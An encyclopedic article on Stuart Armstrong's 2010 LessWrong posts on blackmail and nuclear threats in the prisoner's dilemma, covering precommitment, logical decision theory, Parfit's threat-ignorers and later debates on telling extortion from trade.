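# Stuart Armstrong's "Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma" and the dispute over telling blackmail from trade

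## Precommitment and the blackmail model behind the post

"Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma" is a short piece of game theory written as a bedroom farce. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted the piece on 10 March 2010 to LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. In the story, a Baron who can bind himself to a conditional plan gets a Countess to cooperate with him in a game where both would normally betray each other. Then the butler leaves two nuclear bombs by the bed, and the Baron uses the same power to take all the game's gains for himself. The post belongs to a long argument among people who study decision theory (the theory of rational choice) about when an agent should give in to a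 threat and how a threat differs from an offer of trade. "Blackmail" here means any extortion by threat, whether or not there is a secret to reveal.

The story is a sequel to *The Blackmail Equation*, which Armstrong had published twelve minutes earlier, according to the timestamps on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Both posts have the same two characters and the same reasoning, and both use a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky had presented it at a small workshop at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Armstrong retold it "filtered through my own understanding" and took responsibility for any errors. Yudkowsky commented that Armstrong had probably misunderstood one of his points. Another participant admitted to having left the workshop more confused than before, and Armstrong replied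 that this person might be the wiser of the two. He then replaced one argument, deleted several lines and added a formal version of the model. The account below follows the corrected text.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Armstrong uses these payoffs, with the Baron's number first in each pair:

| (Baron, Countess) | Countess cooperates | Countess defects |
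|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Baron defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the Countess cooperates, the Baron gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. He does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for the Countess, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs to decide to defect.

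The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game generally by the inequalities T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Armstrong's payoffs fit this definition, since 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

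The players would still both defect if one of them moved second and could respond to the other's move. The second player would then have four plans: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player, or do the opposite. The second player has reason to announce copying, but once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by copying, and the first player can foresee this. Defection by both is still the only equilibrium (a pair of plans from which neither player gains by switching alone). David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps with the other's harvest, because neither trusts the other to return the favour, and both lose their crops.

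### Precommitment

The second player has no way to bind themselves to the announced plan. Precommitment means that a player fixes in advance what they will do in a given situation, even if doing it will then leave them worse off.

The classic treatment of precommitment is by the economist Schelling (1956), who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, since the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

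The seller has to see the buyer's commitment, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also have made a commitment of his own. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There the first person to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by post, both may sign binding letters before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

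Commitment is harder to make work for threats. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes a game in which a victim may resist or comply and a threatener may accept the result or punish. He first gave it as a lecture fifty-one years before Armstrong's posts appeared. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which gives every threat what Ellsberg called a certain built-in implausibility. His four remedies are to bind oneself irrevocably, to put up a forfeit, to leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, and to appear or be irrational.

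### Newcomb's problem and logical decision theory

The other piece of background is a puzzle about prediction. Omega, an alien and an excellent predictor of human behaviour, presents a player with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega has already filled the boxes and left. Should the player take only the opaque box or both?

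In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box tend to end up rich. But that box is already full or empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. This argument for taking both has the same form as the argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each decide whether to leave their own $1,000 behind, and a player who leaves it puts $1,000,000 in the other's box. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where leaving the $1,000 is cooperating and taking it is defecting. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the players are exact copies of each other, and so bound to choose alike, each also faces something very like Newcomb's problem.

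Causal decision theory, the dominant view among philosophers working on the subject, tells an agent to choose the act with the best causal consequences, which means taking both boxes. Its traditional rival, evidential decision theory, recommends the act that would be the best news, which means taking one. Logical decision theory is a newer family that also recommends taking one box. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives its rule as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm". The agent reasons as though it sets the result of its own procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts that procedure, including inside Omega's head. The family includes updateless decision theory, which the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* credits to Wei Dai in 2009, timeless decision theory, which it credits to Yudkowsky in 2010, and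 the later functional decision theory. An agent that follows such a theory often doesn't need bets or oaths to commit itself. For example, a driver who reads faces well might rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller is going to hand over $1,000 in town. This kind of agent pays on arrival because the driver foresaw that it would, even though nothing then forces it to. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, lists blackmail first among the cases where, on the standard view, an agent would be better off irrational.

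### The Baron, the Countess and the four tactics

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, and the Baron considers demanding money for his silence. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100 units of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a person. If the Countess pays, she loses 10 units and he gains 10.

| (Baron, Countess) | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
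|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Baron stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

In the first case, the Baron cannot commit himself, and he decides whether to reveal after the Countess decides whether to pay. Revealing would leave him 100 worse off whether or not she has paid, so he will keep quiet either way. The Countess knows this, so his threat, like the second farmer's promise, is not credible. She keeps her money, and the result is (0, 0).

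Armstrong then lets the Baron commit to what Armstrong calls a tactic, which specifies a response to each action the Countess might take. Since each side has two actions, the Baron has four possible tactics, which correspond to the four plans of the second player in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her payoff if she pays | Her payoff if she refuses | Result (Baron, Countess) |
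|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silence | −110 | 0 | she refuses: (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | −110 | −100 | she refuses: (−100, −100) |
| Not-a-word | silence | silence | −10 | 0 | she refuses: (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | silence | reveal | −10 | −100 | she pays: (10, −10) |

The Countess does better by paying than by refusing only under the blackmail tactic. The Baron compares the four results, sees that 10 is the most he can get, and commits to blackmail, so the Countess pays. The size of the payment hardly matters to the argument, since against this tactic she would pay any sum that cost her less than 100.

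### How the Baron avoids an infinite regress

This reasoning leads to an endless regress, because the Baron has to predict the Countess to choose a tactic, while she is trying to predict him. Armstrong avoids this by having the Baron assume, for each tactic he considers, that the Countess expects him to use it. When he considers being an anti-blackmailer, for example, he assumes that she would take him for one. She then has nothing left to predict and only has to choose between two numbers, so he can work out her choice.

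Armstrong later added a formal version that shows why the calculation stops. The Baron's program takes the Countess's source code as input, computes how her program would respond if told he had adopted each of the four tactics, and selects the tactic with the best result for him. Her program takes two inputs, a fact about the world and the Baron's source code. If the fact doesn't settle his tactic, her program runs his to find it. It then takes his tactic as given and picks her best reply. His program always supplies a tactic when it calls hers, so hers never has to call his in turn, and the nesting stops after two levels.

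The two programs predict each other correctly, but Armstrong admitted that they do badly against opponents in general and can fall into infinite loops. The Baron's program runs its search only if the Countess would accept his behaviour as fixed, and it has no instructions for what to do otherwise.

### Superior epistemic vantage

Armstrong gives four conditions for human players. The Countess must be unable to react to the Baron's action, and he must be able to react to hers, so he must act after her. He must also be able to precommit to a specific tactic, and she must find the precommitment plausible. He therefore chooses his tactic before she decides and carries it out afterwards.

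For two artificial agents that run known decision procedures, the list becomes more exact:

- The Baron and the Countess exchange source code.
- Both are rational.
- The Countess's only tactics are to pay and not to pay.
- The Baron's tactics are conditional on her decision.
- In the Baron's model of her, the Countess takes his decision as given and does not think that she can affect it.
- The Countess does in fact see it that way.

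A player in the Baron's position has what Yudkowsky called a superior epistemic vantage, meaning that he chooses among conditional tactics while the other player treats his choice as a fixed fact. The last two conditions matter most. They describe how this particular Countess thinks and do not follow from her being rational. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that the Baron could always secure such a position. He claimed that the Baron wins if he happens to have it.

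Two players cannot hold the vantage over each other. For the Baron to hold it, the Countess must take his tactic as given and look only for her best reply. To hold it as well, she would have to try different tactics and see how his choice changed, so she could not take his choice as given. One of them would be wrong about the other. Armstrong first argued that mutual vantage would send the players into an infinite loop, but he withdrew the argument because it applied only to certain naive algorithms. A similar problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma when each player's choice depends on the other's. If one resolves to do the same as her opponent and he resolves to do the opposite of what she does, no pair of moves satisfies both. The game theorist Nigel Howard, whose solution the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, arranged such games in a strict hierarchy. At each new level, one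 player gains plans that respond to the other's options on the level below, and the other does not.

In a footnote, Armstrong calls his own argument "a lie" that spares the reader a tedious true version. In the true version, the Countess may speculate that the Baron will do something else, and she may have a dozen more options, as long as both of them know that the speculation will not affect her decision and that she cannot use the options. The condition is essentially that nothing she thinks can change what the Baron does.

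Omega holds the same position in Newcomb's problem. Its conditional tactic is to give a full box to a player who takes one box and an empty box to a player who takes both. The player has no matching tactic of the form "if Omega adopts that rule I will take both boxes, and if it doesn't I will take one". Like the Countess, the player has to accept the rule as a fact and then make a simple choice. The likeness is only structural, since Omega wants nothing from the player and is not extorting them.

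A third party can hold the vantage over the Baron in the same way. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, announces that he will shoot the Baron for adopting blackmail or blabbermouth, and leave him alone if he adopts either of the other two tactics. The Baron must take this as fixed. Blackmail would now get him 10 units but also get him shot, so he chooses anti-blackmail or not-a-word, and the outcome is (0, 0). No loop arises, because the Archduke responds to the Baron's tactics but the Baron cannot respond to the Archduke's. The three form a ladder much like Howard's.

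One commenter thought the Archduke did not need a vantage point, because he could make revealing the affair unacceptable to the Baron and let both the Baron and the Countess know it. On Armstrong's assumptions, this would not protect the Countess. The Baron can commit to anything, including revealing the affair and being shot for it, so she would still believe his threat and pay, and he would never have to carry it out. The Archduke's original threat works because it punishes the Baron for adopting the blackmail tactic, whether or not she pays.

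### The cost of a threat that succeeds

The same reasoning applies to any loss that the Baron would suffer only if the Countess refused. If his loss from revelation in the table were a million instead of 100, the blackmail tactic would still yield (10, −10), because she pays and he stays silent. In Armstrong's extreme examples, the Baron might threaten to reveal the affair, sell his children into slavery, kill his dogs, burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, or even to switch on an AI hostile to humanity. None of these threats would leave him worse off, provided that he could still commit to carrying them out.

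That proviso removes the difficulty Ellsberg put at the centre of the subject, which is making the threat credible. Schelling observed that a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Armstrong's Baron does not need to look unstable, because the Countess can read his source code. The conclusion also depends on her never making a mistake. If there were one chance in ten that she would refuse, the Baron's expected payoff from blackmail would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, and he would do better to keep quiet. The worse the harm they would both suffer, the smaller the chance of refusal must be for blackmail to be worthwhile.

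With perfect players and perfect commitment, that chance is zero. The threatener never carries out a threat that always succeeds, so the harm it would do him doesn't affect his decision. The same holds in Armstrong's second post, where the Baron threatens a nuclear explosion that would kill them both.

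## The nuclear option and what gives the threatener the upper hand

Armstrong's second post begins with the Baron and the Countess still in bed. She has paid him, and they pass the time by playing a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. The Baron again has the superior epistemic vantage and can choose from four tactics.

### The game before the bombs

| Baron's tactic | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her payoff if she cooperates | Her payoff if she defects | Result (Baron, Countess) |
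|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | he defects | he cooperates | 0 | 5 | she defects: (0, 5) |
| Trusting soul | he cooperates | he cooperates | 3 | 5 | she defects: (0, 5) |
| Bastard | he defects | he defects | 0 | 1 | she defects: (1, 1) |
| Copycat | he cooperates | he defects | 3 | 1 | she cooperates: (3, 3) |

The Baron does best by playing copycat, so they both cooperate and get 3 each. The Countess can believe his promise to copy her because he can commit himself. She gains from his commitment too, since without it each would have got only 1. In the blackmail story, his ability to commit made her lose 10.

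She does well here because she is sure of at least 1 if she defects, whatever the Baron does, so he has to give her more than that to make her cooperate. With Armstrong's four tactics, he can do that only by giving her 3. If he could also commit to randomizing his response, he could get more for himself. Suppose he always answered defection with defection, but answered cooperation with cooperation only 40% of the time. She would expect 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she would still cooperate, and he would expect 4.2.

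### Two bombs and twenty-seven tactics

The Baron and the Countess then each pick up a bomb, and he proposes another round. If either of them sets off a bomb, both lose everything, which Armstrong writes as a payoff of minus infinity.

| (Baron, Countess) | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | −∞ for both |
| Baron defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | −∞ for both |
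| Baron nukes | −∞ for both | −∞ for both | −∞ for both |

The Baron adopts a tactic that Armstrong calls nuclear blackmail. He will defect if the Countess cooperates, and set off his bomb if she does anything else. Cooperating brings her 0, and her other two actions bring minus infinity, so she cooperates and he gets 5. That is the highest payoff in the table, so no other tactic could earn him more.

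Armstrong says that the Baron has nine tactics to choose from, but the number is 27. A tactic gives one of three responses to each of three actions, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 possibilities. If the Countess sets off her bomb, however, they are both ruined whatever the Baron does, so his response to that action makes no difference. The 27 tactics therefore fall into nine groups of three, with these results:

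| Baron's response if she cooperates | He cooperates if she defects | He defects if she defects | He nukes if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| He defects | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | (5, 0) |
| He nukes | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | −∞ for both |

Exactly three tactics give the Baron a payoff of 5. In all of them, he defects if she cooperates and nukes if she defects. They differ only in what he does if she nukes first. One reader of the post suggested a variant called "Please nuke me", in which he cooperates if she nukes first. Another reader couldn't see how this differed from nuclear blackmail, and the two do have the same results.

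Armstrong concludes that the bombs let the blackmailer force the outcome he likes best, where before he could only force cooperation. The Countess could always secure 1 by defecting, but now the Baron can ruin her whatever she does, so she will accept even 0 if he makes ruin the alternative. Her own bomb doesn't help her, because she can't make its use depend on what he does. If she had held the advantage instead, she would have got 5 and he nothing with the same payoffs. With an infinite loss at stake, any chance that she would refuse would make the threat a bad bet for the Baron.

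### Marriage as a pair of bombs

The comments under the post contain one other attempt to apply the idea. A reader imagined a man and a woman who are in a prisoner's dilemma because each would enjoy the freedom to have affairs but would lose more from the other's affairs than they gained from their own. The reader suggested that both, in effect, buy nukes by buying a marriage licence that brings enough punishment for infidelity to keep them faithful.

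Someone replied that a contract works differently. A prenuptial agreement might give the wronged partner a larger share of the couple's property, or a fixed sum for each affair. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, and the wronged partner can punish it without ruining both of them. The same remedy works in Armstrong's first table if both players sign a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2.5. A lone defector then gets 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from joint defection. Cooperation now strictly dominates defection for both players, and neither has to read the other's source code or move second. Schelling's house buyer used his bet to change his own payoffs in a similar way.

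The first reader agreed that a transfer of property isn't much like a weapon, and thought the analogy would fit better in a society where adultery brought great shame on both partners. Much of the remaining discussion is about a comma in the original comment and the difference between "which" and "that".

### Whether the Baron could commit himself

The more serious objections appeared under *The Blackmail Equation*. One commenter told Armstrong, "you've neutered the prisoner's dilemma", arguing that it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do, and that Armstrong had assumed away almost all of that difficulty. The commenter thought the post about nukes was worse in this respect.

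The payoffs support the complaint. If the Countess defects, the Baron can still get 1 by defecting as well, but his threat requires him to choose infinite loss instead. Copycat requires him only to take 3 when he could have had 5. He makes that sacrifice every time copycat works, whereas with the bomb he loses something only when the threat fails. But a Baron whose powers of commitment were good but not perfect might manage the small sacrifice and not the infinite one. The Countess would then have nothing to fear from the bombs, and the two players would be back at (3, 3).

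Armstrong builds his answer into the model by letting the players read each other's source code. People can't do this, which is partly why Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art and said it was beyond the scope of logic. He also pointed out that the players' estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

The same difficulty came up in a LessWrong argument about real bombs. Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, asked why the United States had not announced at the end of the Second World War that it would nuke any country that tried to develop a nuclear weapon. He thought it would then never have had to nuke anyone. Another participant asked whether he would have bombed London if Britain had gone ahead. He replied that, if secret diplomacy failed, he would tell the British people to vote out their government and threaten to destroy a list of sites, one a day. In *Is this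 rationality, or the politics of two-year-olds with nukes?*, an exchange from the same discussion, one side argued that a country that carried out such a threat would have lost, even if its victim had lost more. The other side answered that the threat was then not credible and the plan failed, "no exotic decision theory necessary". Wei Dai's plan works only if the country making the threat would rather drop the bomb than see nuclear weapons spread, or has found a way to bind itself to the threat.

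### Who commits first

Suppose the Baron can bind himself to carry out his threat. The first question under *The Blackmail Equation* was what would stop the Countess from having already committed never to respond to blackmail. A commenter answered that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron has already committed to his threat, the Countess gains nothing by committing to refuse, since he will carry it out anyway. He gains nothing by threatening her if he knows that she committed first. So if he does threaten her, we can infer that she had not committed.

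Another participant objected that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including those that never arise. On this view, the agent can discover its strategy or reveal it to others, but it doesn't acquire one at any particular moment. Several people disagreed, arguing that an agent can rewrite its code and that a person can make a resolution at half past ten that changes what they do at eleven. The two main disputants eventually agreed that a person may run one algorithm at ten and a different one at eleven.

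The remaining question was how timing affects who wins. A commenter called FAWS said it depends on who learns of the other's commitment before making their own. The test case was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega tosses a coin and, on one result, asks you for $100. On the other result, it would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 when asked. FAWS would pay, even if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, before FAWS had thought about such problems.

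One commenter went further and argued that a rational agent never needs to make a commitment. The agent should, on this view, take whatever action it wishes it had committed to earlier. The Baron would find this policy in the Countess's code and see that a threat would fail. The commenter called the policy "free precommitment", and it comes close to the rule that logical decision theory gives.

FAWS had also proposed an exception. The Countess should give in only to a blackmailer who would threaten her even if he knew she would refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made him that way. Without the second condition, a calculating Baron could make himself reckless to get paid. A critic thought this exception would leave her open to any normal blackmailer. FAWS replied that most normal blackmailers don't bother with people who are known not to pay.

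Other commenters expected a race to commit. The Countess might commit to revealing the affair herself if the Baron blackmailed her. He might then commit to blackmailing her no matter what, and so on until one of them backed down or they made each other miserable. A later LessWrong post, *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the same danger using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive at each other and the one who swerves loses. If both drivers respond only to immediate incentives, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. The post adds that reputation usually protects agents who respond this way. A child who expects to meet the school bully again won't hand over lunch money if doing so will invite more bullying. The Countess plays only once, for very high stakes, and has no such reputation to protect.

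Another commenter pointed out that the Countess could blackmail the Baron in return in a second round. Say they have 100 each, and each would pay any sum that left them with at least 20. The Baron demands 80, which gives him 180 and leaves her with 20. She then threatens to reveal the affair unless he pays 160, which would reverse their positions. The money could go back and forth forever. Armstrong's model avoids this by giving the vantage to one player for one decision.

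### A Countess designed to lose

When two programs exchange source code, neither has to commit before the other. The result depends on which program treats the other's choice as fixed, and in Armstrong's model the Countess's does. The first version of *The Blackmail Equation* said that she could not gain the upper hand over the Baron and escape. Yudkowsky replied that the workshop had reached no such conclusion. The point was only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". A different Countess might refuse to pay no matter what the Baron did, and if his program then ran forever, that was "not really the Countess's problem". Armstrong accepted that he had listed the conditions under which she could be blackmailed. He added that if she could stop treating the Baron's choice as fixed, she had never really treated it as fixed.

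One commenter objected to calling the Baron's advantage "epistemic". The Countess predicts the Baron correctly, but she loses because she always gives the best reply to his tactic. The commenter called this a defective decision algorithm. Someone answered that nobody yet knew how to design an algorithm that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so every algorithm anyone could build at the time was defective in this sense.

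Yudkowsky had suggested at the workshop that the solution was probably to "respond to offers, not to threats". Always defecting would be a poor substitute. If the Countess did so, the Baron would get 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting and minus infinity by using the bomb, so he would defect and they would get 1 each. She would escape the nuclear blackmail but lose the 3 she would have got from copycat. If she cooperated with a copycat and refused a nuclear blackmailer, the Baron would choose copycat and she would get her 3, but she needs a way to tell the two tactics apart.

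### Parfit's threat-ignorers

A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Derek Parfit had already covered this ground in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a world where everyone is transparent, meaning unable to deceive anyone, and where nobody does what they believe will be worse for themselves. In this world it is an advantage to become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats. Because everyone believes their threats, they can demand the largest share of any joint gain, or even enslave others by threatening mutual destruction. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, however bad the consequences. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten someone they know to be a threat-ignorer, because they would have to carry out the threat and suffer for it.

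Parfit's example resembles Armstrong's second game. Two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow it up with a bomb. Killing the master would not help, since the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit noticed that this works only because the master "foolishly" failed to threaten in advance that he would disregard any such change, which is how a commitment race begins.

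Then the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit says that the refusal was irrational, because the slave knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one, although it had been rational to become someone who would refuse. An advocate of "free precommitment" would call the refusal rational, because on that view an act is rational if it would have been rational to commit to it. Both agree that it is better to be a threat-ignorer. They disagree about whether refusing is still rational when it can no longer deter anyone, which happens only after a mistake like the master's. Armstrong's Baron reads the Countess's code and forgets nothing, so he would never threaten a Countess who ignored threats.

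Parfit also considers what happens if everyone changes. Ignoring threats can only save a person from loss, while making them brings gains at someone else's expense. Whatever others do, each person probably does better by carrying out their own threats and ignoring other people's. But if everyone does this, threats become useless and the risk of a fatal mistake rises, so everyone may end up worse off than if nobody had changed. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes that one person's change doesn't cause everyone else to make the same change. Parfit thinks this is reasonable in a large society, but it wouldn't be for two copies of one program.

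With Parfit's definitions, the Countess can also tell copycat from nuclear blackmail. A plan to harm someone unless they comply is a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both parties, and a warning if it would be worse only for the target. When the copycat Baron answers defection with defection, he gets 1 instead of 0, so his plan is a warning. Setting off the bomb would ruin him too, so that plan is a threat. A Countess who ignored threats and heeded warnings would therefore get her 3. But *The Blackmail Equation* opens with a different blackmailer, a stranger who has found out about the affair. If revealing it would not leave the stranger worse off, then by Parfit's definition he has only given the Countess a warning, and she would pay him.

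## What separates a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky advises responding to offers but not to threats. To follow this rule, an agent has to tell the two apart. In reply to the complaint that no known algorithm did this reliably, one commenter under *The Blackmail Equation* said that one existed for rational agents with full knowledge of each other, who should follow the rule "because that is what works best". The commenter found the case without full knowledge too complex. But even an agent with full knowledge must be able to recognise a threat.

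Armstrong returned to the problem three years later in *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), which describes someone who commits to doing X unless another person does Y. Doing X would be bad for the person who commits, who wouldn't do it if Y were out of the question, and the other person would prefer there to be no commitment. If X is publishing letters about an affair and Y is paying money, this is textbook blackmail. But the same form fits an owner who values an object at £9 and commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. Rejecting £9.50 would cost the owner 50p, and the buyer would prefer there to be no commitment, yet this looks like ordinary haggling. If the owner had paid £500 for the object, the demand would seem entirely reasonable, although the form would be the same.

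A commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked why this was more than a choice about how to use a word. Armstrong answered that he wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

### The default

One natural answer is that threats make people worse off and offers don't. Judging this requires a default outcome to compare against. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, starts from the idea that people have a "do nothing" outcome in mind. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options, both worse for the target than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In a trade, the options are better for the target than the default. The Countess's default is to lose nothing, and the Baron makes her choose between losing 10 and losing 100.

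Nesov, a LessWrong contributor who worked on decision theory, doubted that the default was part of the decision problem. By the time the Countess has to choose, she can only lose 10 or 100. The default, in which she would have lost nothing, is no longer available and can't be inferred from those two payoffs. Without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so leaving someone's car intact would count as charity. Nesov suggested that "blackmail" describes an intuition against cooperating whose reasons we can't inspect. If so, people following the advice not to give in to blackmail must still rely mostly on intuition to decide when it applies.

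An example in the comments tests the "do nothing" default. A child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander will pull him out only for $1,000. The commenter Larks thought this seemed like blackmail, even though the child would also drown if the bystander did nothing. Someone else explained that the default here is to save the child, because that is what a person should do. This makes the default depend on morality, so an agent would need a theory of what people owe each other before it could recognise a threat.

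Another commenter proposed asking what the bystander would do if they thought the other person couldn't respond to incentives. Larks would presumably save the child anyway, so his demand for $1,000 would be blackmail. An imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips would let the child drown, so the same demand from it would be an offer. But someone objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't well defined, since such an agent might, for example, follow a random number generator.

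Armstrong made a similar objection in *Semi open thread blackmail*, a 2013 collection of test cases. In one, a dealer has agreed to make a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention its colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150. The buyer prefers black, and the dealer commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. One reader called this blackmail, because the dealer would have no reason to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Armstrong asked about an automated rock that offered £10 at any mention of green paint.

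A more formal proposal, from a related thread, defines the default as the solution of a modified game in which the time between moves grows without limit and the players give no weight to later moves. The Countess would then ignore any future revelation and keep her money, and the Baron would keep quiet, which gives the expected (0, 0). The proposal doesn't settle the drowning child case, because a selfish bystander who gave no weight to a later reward wouldn't attempt the rescue. Its proposer also saw no reason in game theory to treat threats that push someone below the default differently from other threats.

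### Armstrong's game tree

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong made the default the first branch of a game tree. The blackmailer either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. The victim of a threat can surrender or resist. If she resists, he can carry out the threat or back down. Armstrong gives these conditions for extortion:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the blackmailer.
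- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the blackmailer than backing down or leaving the default in place.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The Baron's letters meet all of them. He gets 10 if the Countess surrenders, 0 if he backs down or never threatens her, and −100 if he reveals the affair. She gets −10 if she surrenders, 0 under the default, and −100 if he carries out the threat.

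Armstrong uses the last condition to separate extortion from ordinary negotiation, in which each side keeps threatening to walk away, but a buyer is no worse off than before if the seller leaves. The condition is redundant for threats that work, because the victim surrenders only if resisting would be worse. If surrender is already worse than the default, the carried-out threat must be worse still.

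Whether something is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the default, and Armstrong admitted that people dispute what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union took it to be a country's right to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When managers want to cut pay, a union can argue that the default is the decent pay the company has long given, while the managers answer that it is a profitable company. If two people must trade food and water to survive, both die without a deal, but it is odd to measure a bargain against an outcome that neither would allow. Negotiators also try to move the default. For example, a negotiator may say that his president is crazy and needs a concession to calm him down.

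In the 2013 discussion, Kennaway thought there was little to dispute. He argued that the zero point is the state of things before the negotiation, and that both sides know what it is. A blackmailer takes that state away, while a shopkeeper only adds an option to it. Nesov replied with the example of a landslide already heading for someone's uninsured house. The owner's situation will get worse whether or not anyone negotiates, so the state before the negotiation includes a forecast. He asked how the landslide differs from an opponent whose decision procedure is already going to produce harm.

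One reader of Armstrong's later post suggested using property rights as the default and assigning them so that people rarely need to bargain afterwards. The reader thought this would obviously have kept the missiles out of Cuba, but others didn't find it obvious, given the missiles in Turkey. Armstrong thought having an agreed default mattered more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he repeated that little besides the default separates extortion from an offer of trade.

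### The target's reputation

Another reader of the game-tree post proposed a test based on reputation. People are better off if others know that they refuse extortion but accept trade. The Baron has no reason to threaten the Countess if he knows that she will never pay, and a shopkeeper who knows that she will never buy anything won't stock what she wants. A commenter under Nesov's post had made the same point, saying that they wanted threateners to choose someone else and traders to choose them.

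Someone objected that this only renames the default, since one still has to ask what would have happened otherwise. The proposer disagreed, saying the question is what would happen if the target behaved differently, or if others had different beliefs about the target. The proposer added that social norms matter only as far as they affect the answer.

The test is harder to apply to bargaining over a price. If a buyer values Armstrong's object at £1,000 and its owner values it at £9, the buyer gains from being known to accept £300 but also from being known to refuse £900. The test therefore classifies each price separately, but not the sale as a whole. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, had suggested in 2013 that a commitment is blackmail if it makes the target wish they had already publicly committed to refusing. Armstrong replied that this covered every example he had come up with, including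 the innocent ones.

Elsewhere on LessWrong, people found more counterexamples to a nearly identical definition. In one, a flatmate who is tired of doing all the chores announces a strike unless the other does half. The lazy flatmate wishes he had committed to never doing chores, so the definition counts this as extortion. It also counts a negotiator's threat to kill a hostage-taker if he harms his hostage, because the hostage-taker would have been better off if he had arranged beforehand for the hostage to be killed automatically. The definition's author replied that people may not call it extortion when someone uses a proportionate threat to disarm another threat.

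### The threatener's cost

A different test is whether the person would still carry out the act if it could not influence anyone. Suppose a man plays loud music and asks his neighbour for $10 to turn it down. If he would play it anyway because he loves loud music, this is an offer. If he plays it only to get people to pay him to stop, it is extortion. In both cases, the neighbour must choose between putting up with the noise and paying $10 to have it turned down.

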